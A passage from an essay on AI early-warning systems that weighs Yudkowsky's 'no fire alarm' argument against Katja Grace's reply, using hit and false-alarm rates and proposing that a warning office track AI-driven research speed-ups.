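Grace gives no numbers, but her account implies that H is above F and that the gap widens as evidence accumulates. Embarrassment would still keep H lower than it could be. Her examples are biased in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's, since most are dangers that people did respond to. Estimating F would also require a list of similar worries that did not come true.

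Her most useful point for a warning office is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it sounds. Writing a cautious rule long before an emergency is less embarrassing than being the first to leave the room. Fixing thresholds and responses in advance could therefore stop embarrassment from raising the criterion. But it can't separate overlapping distributions, so it answers only the second part of Yudkowsky's argument.

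The doubling itself would not settle the disagreement, because its arriving without an alert would be only 2.25 times as likely if H were 0.1 as if H were 0.6. Smaller speed-ups would provide more cases. If companies shared quarterly data, the office could count each time AI sped up a company's research by 20 per cent, and check whether the indicators had risen more often before these speed-ups than in other quarters.
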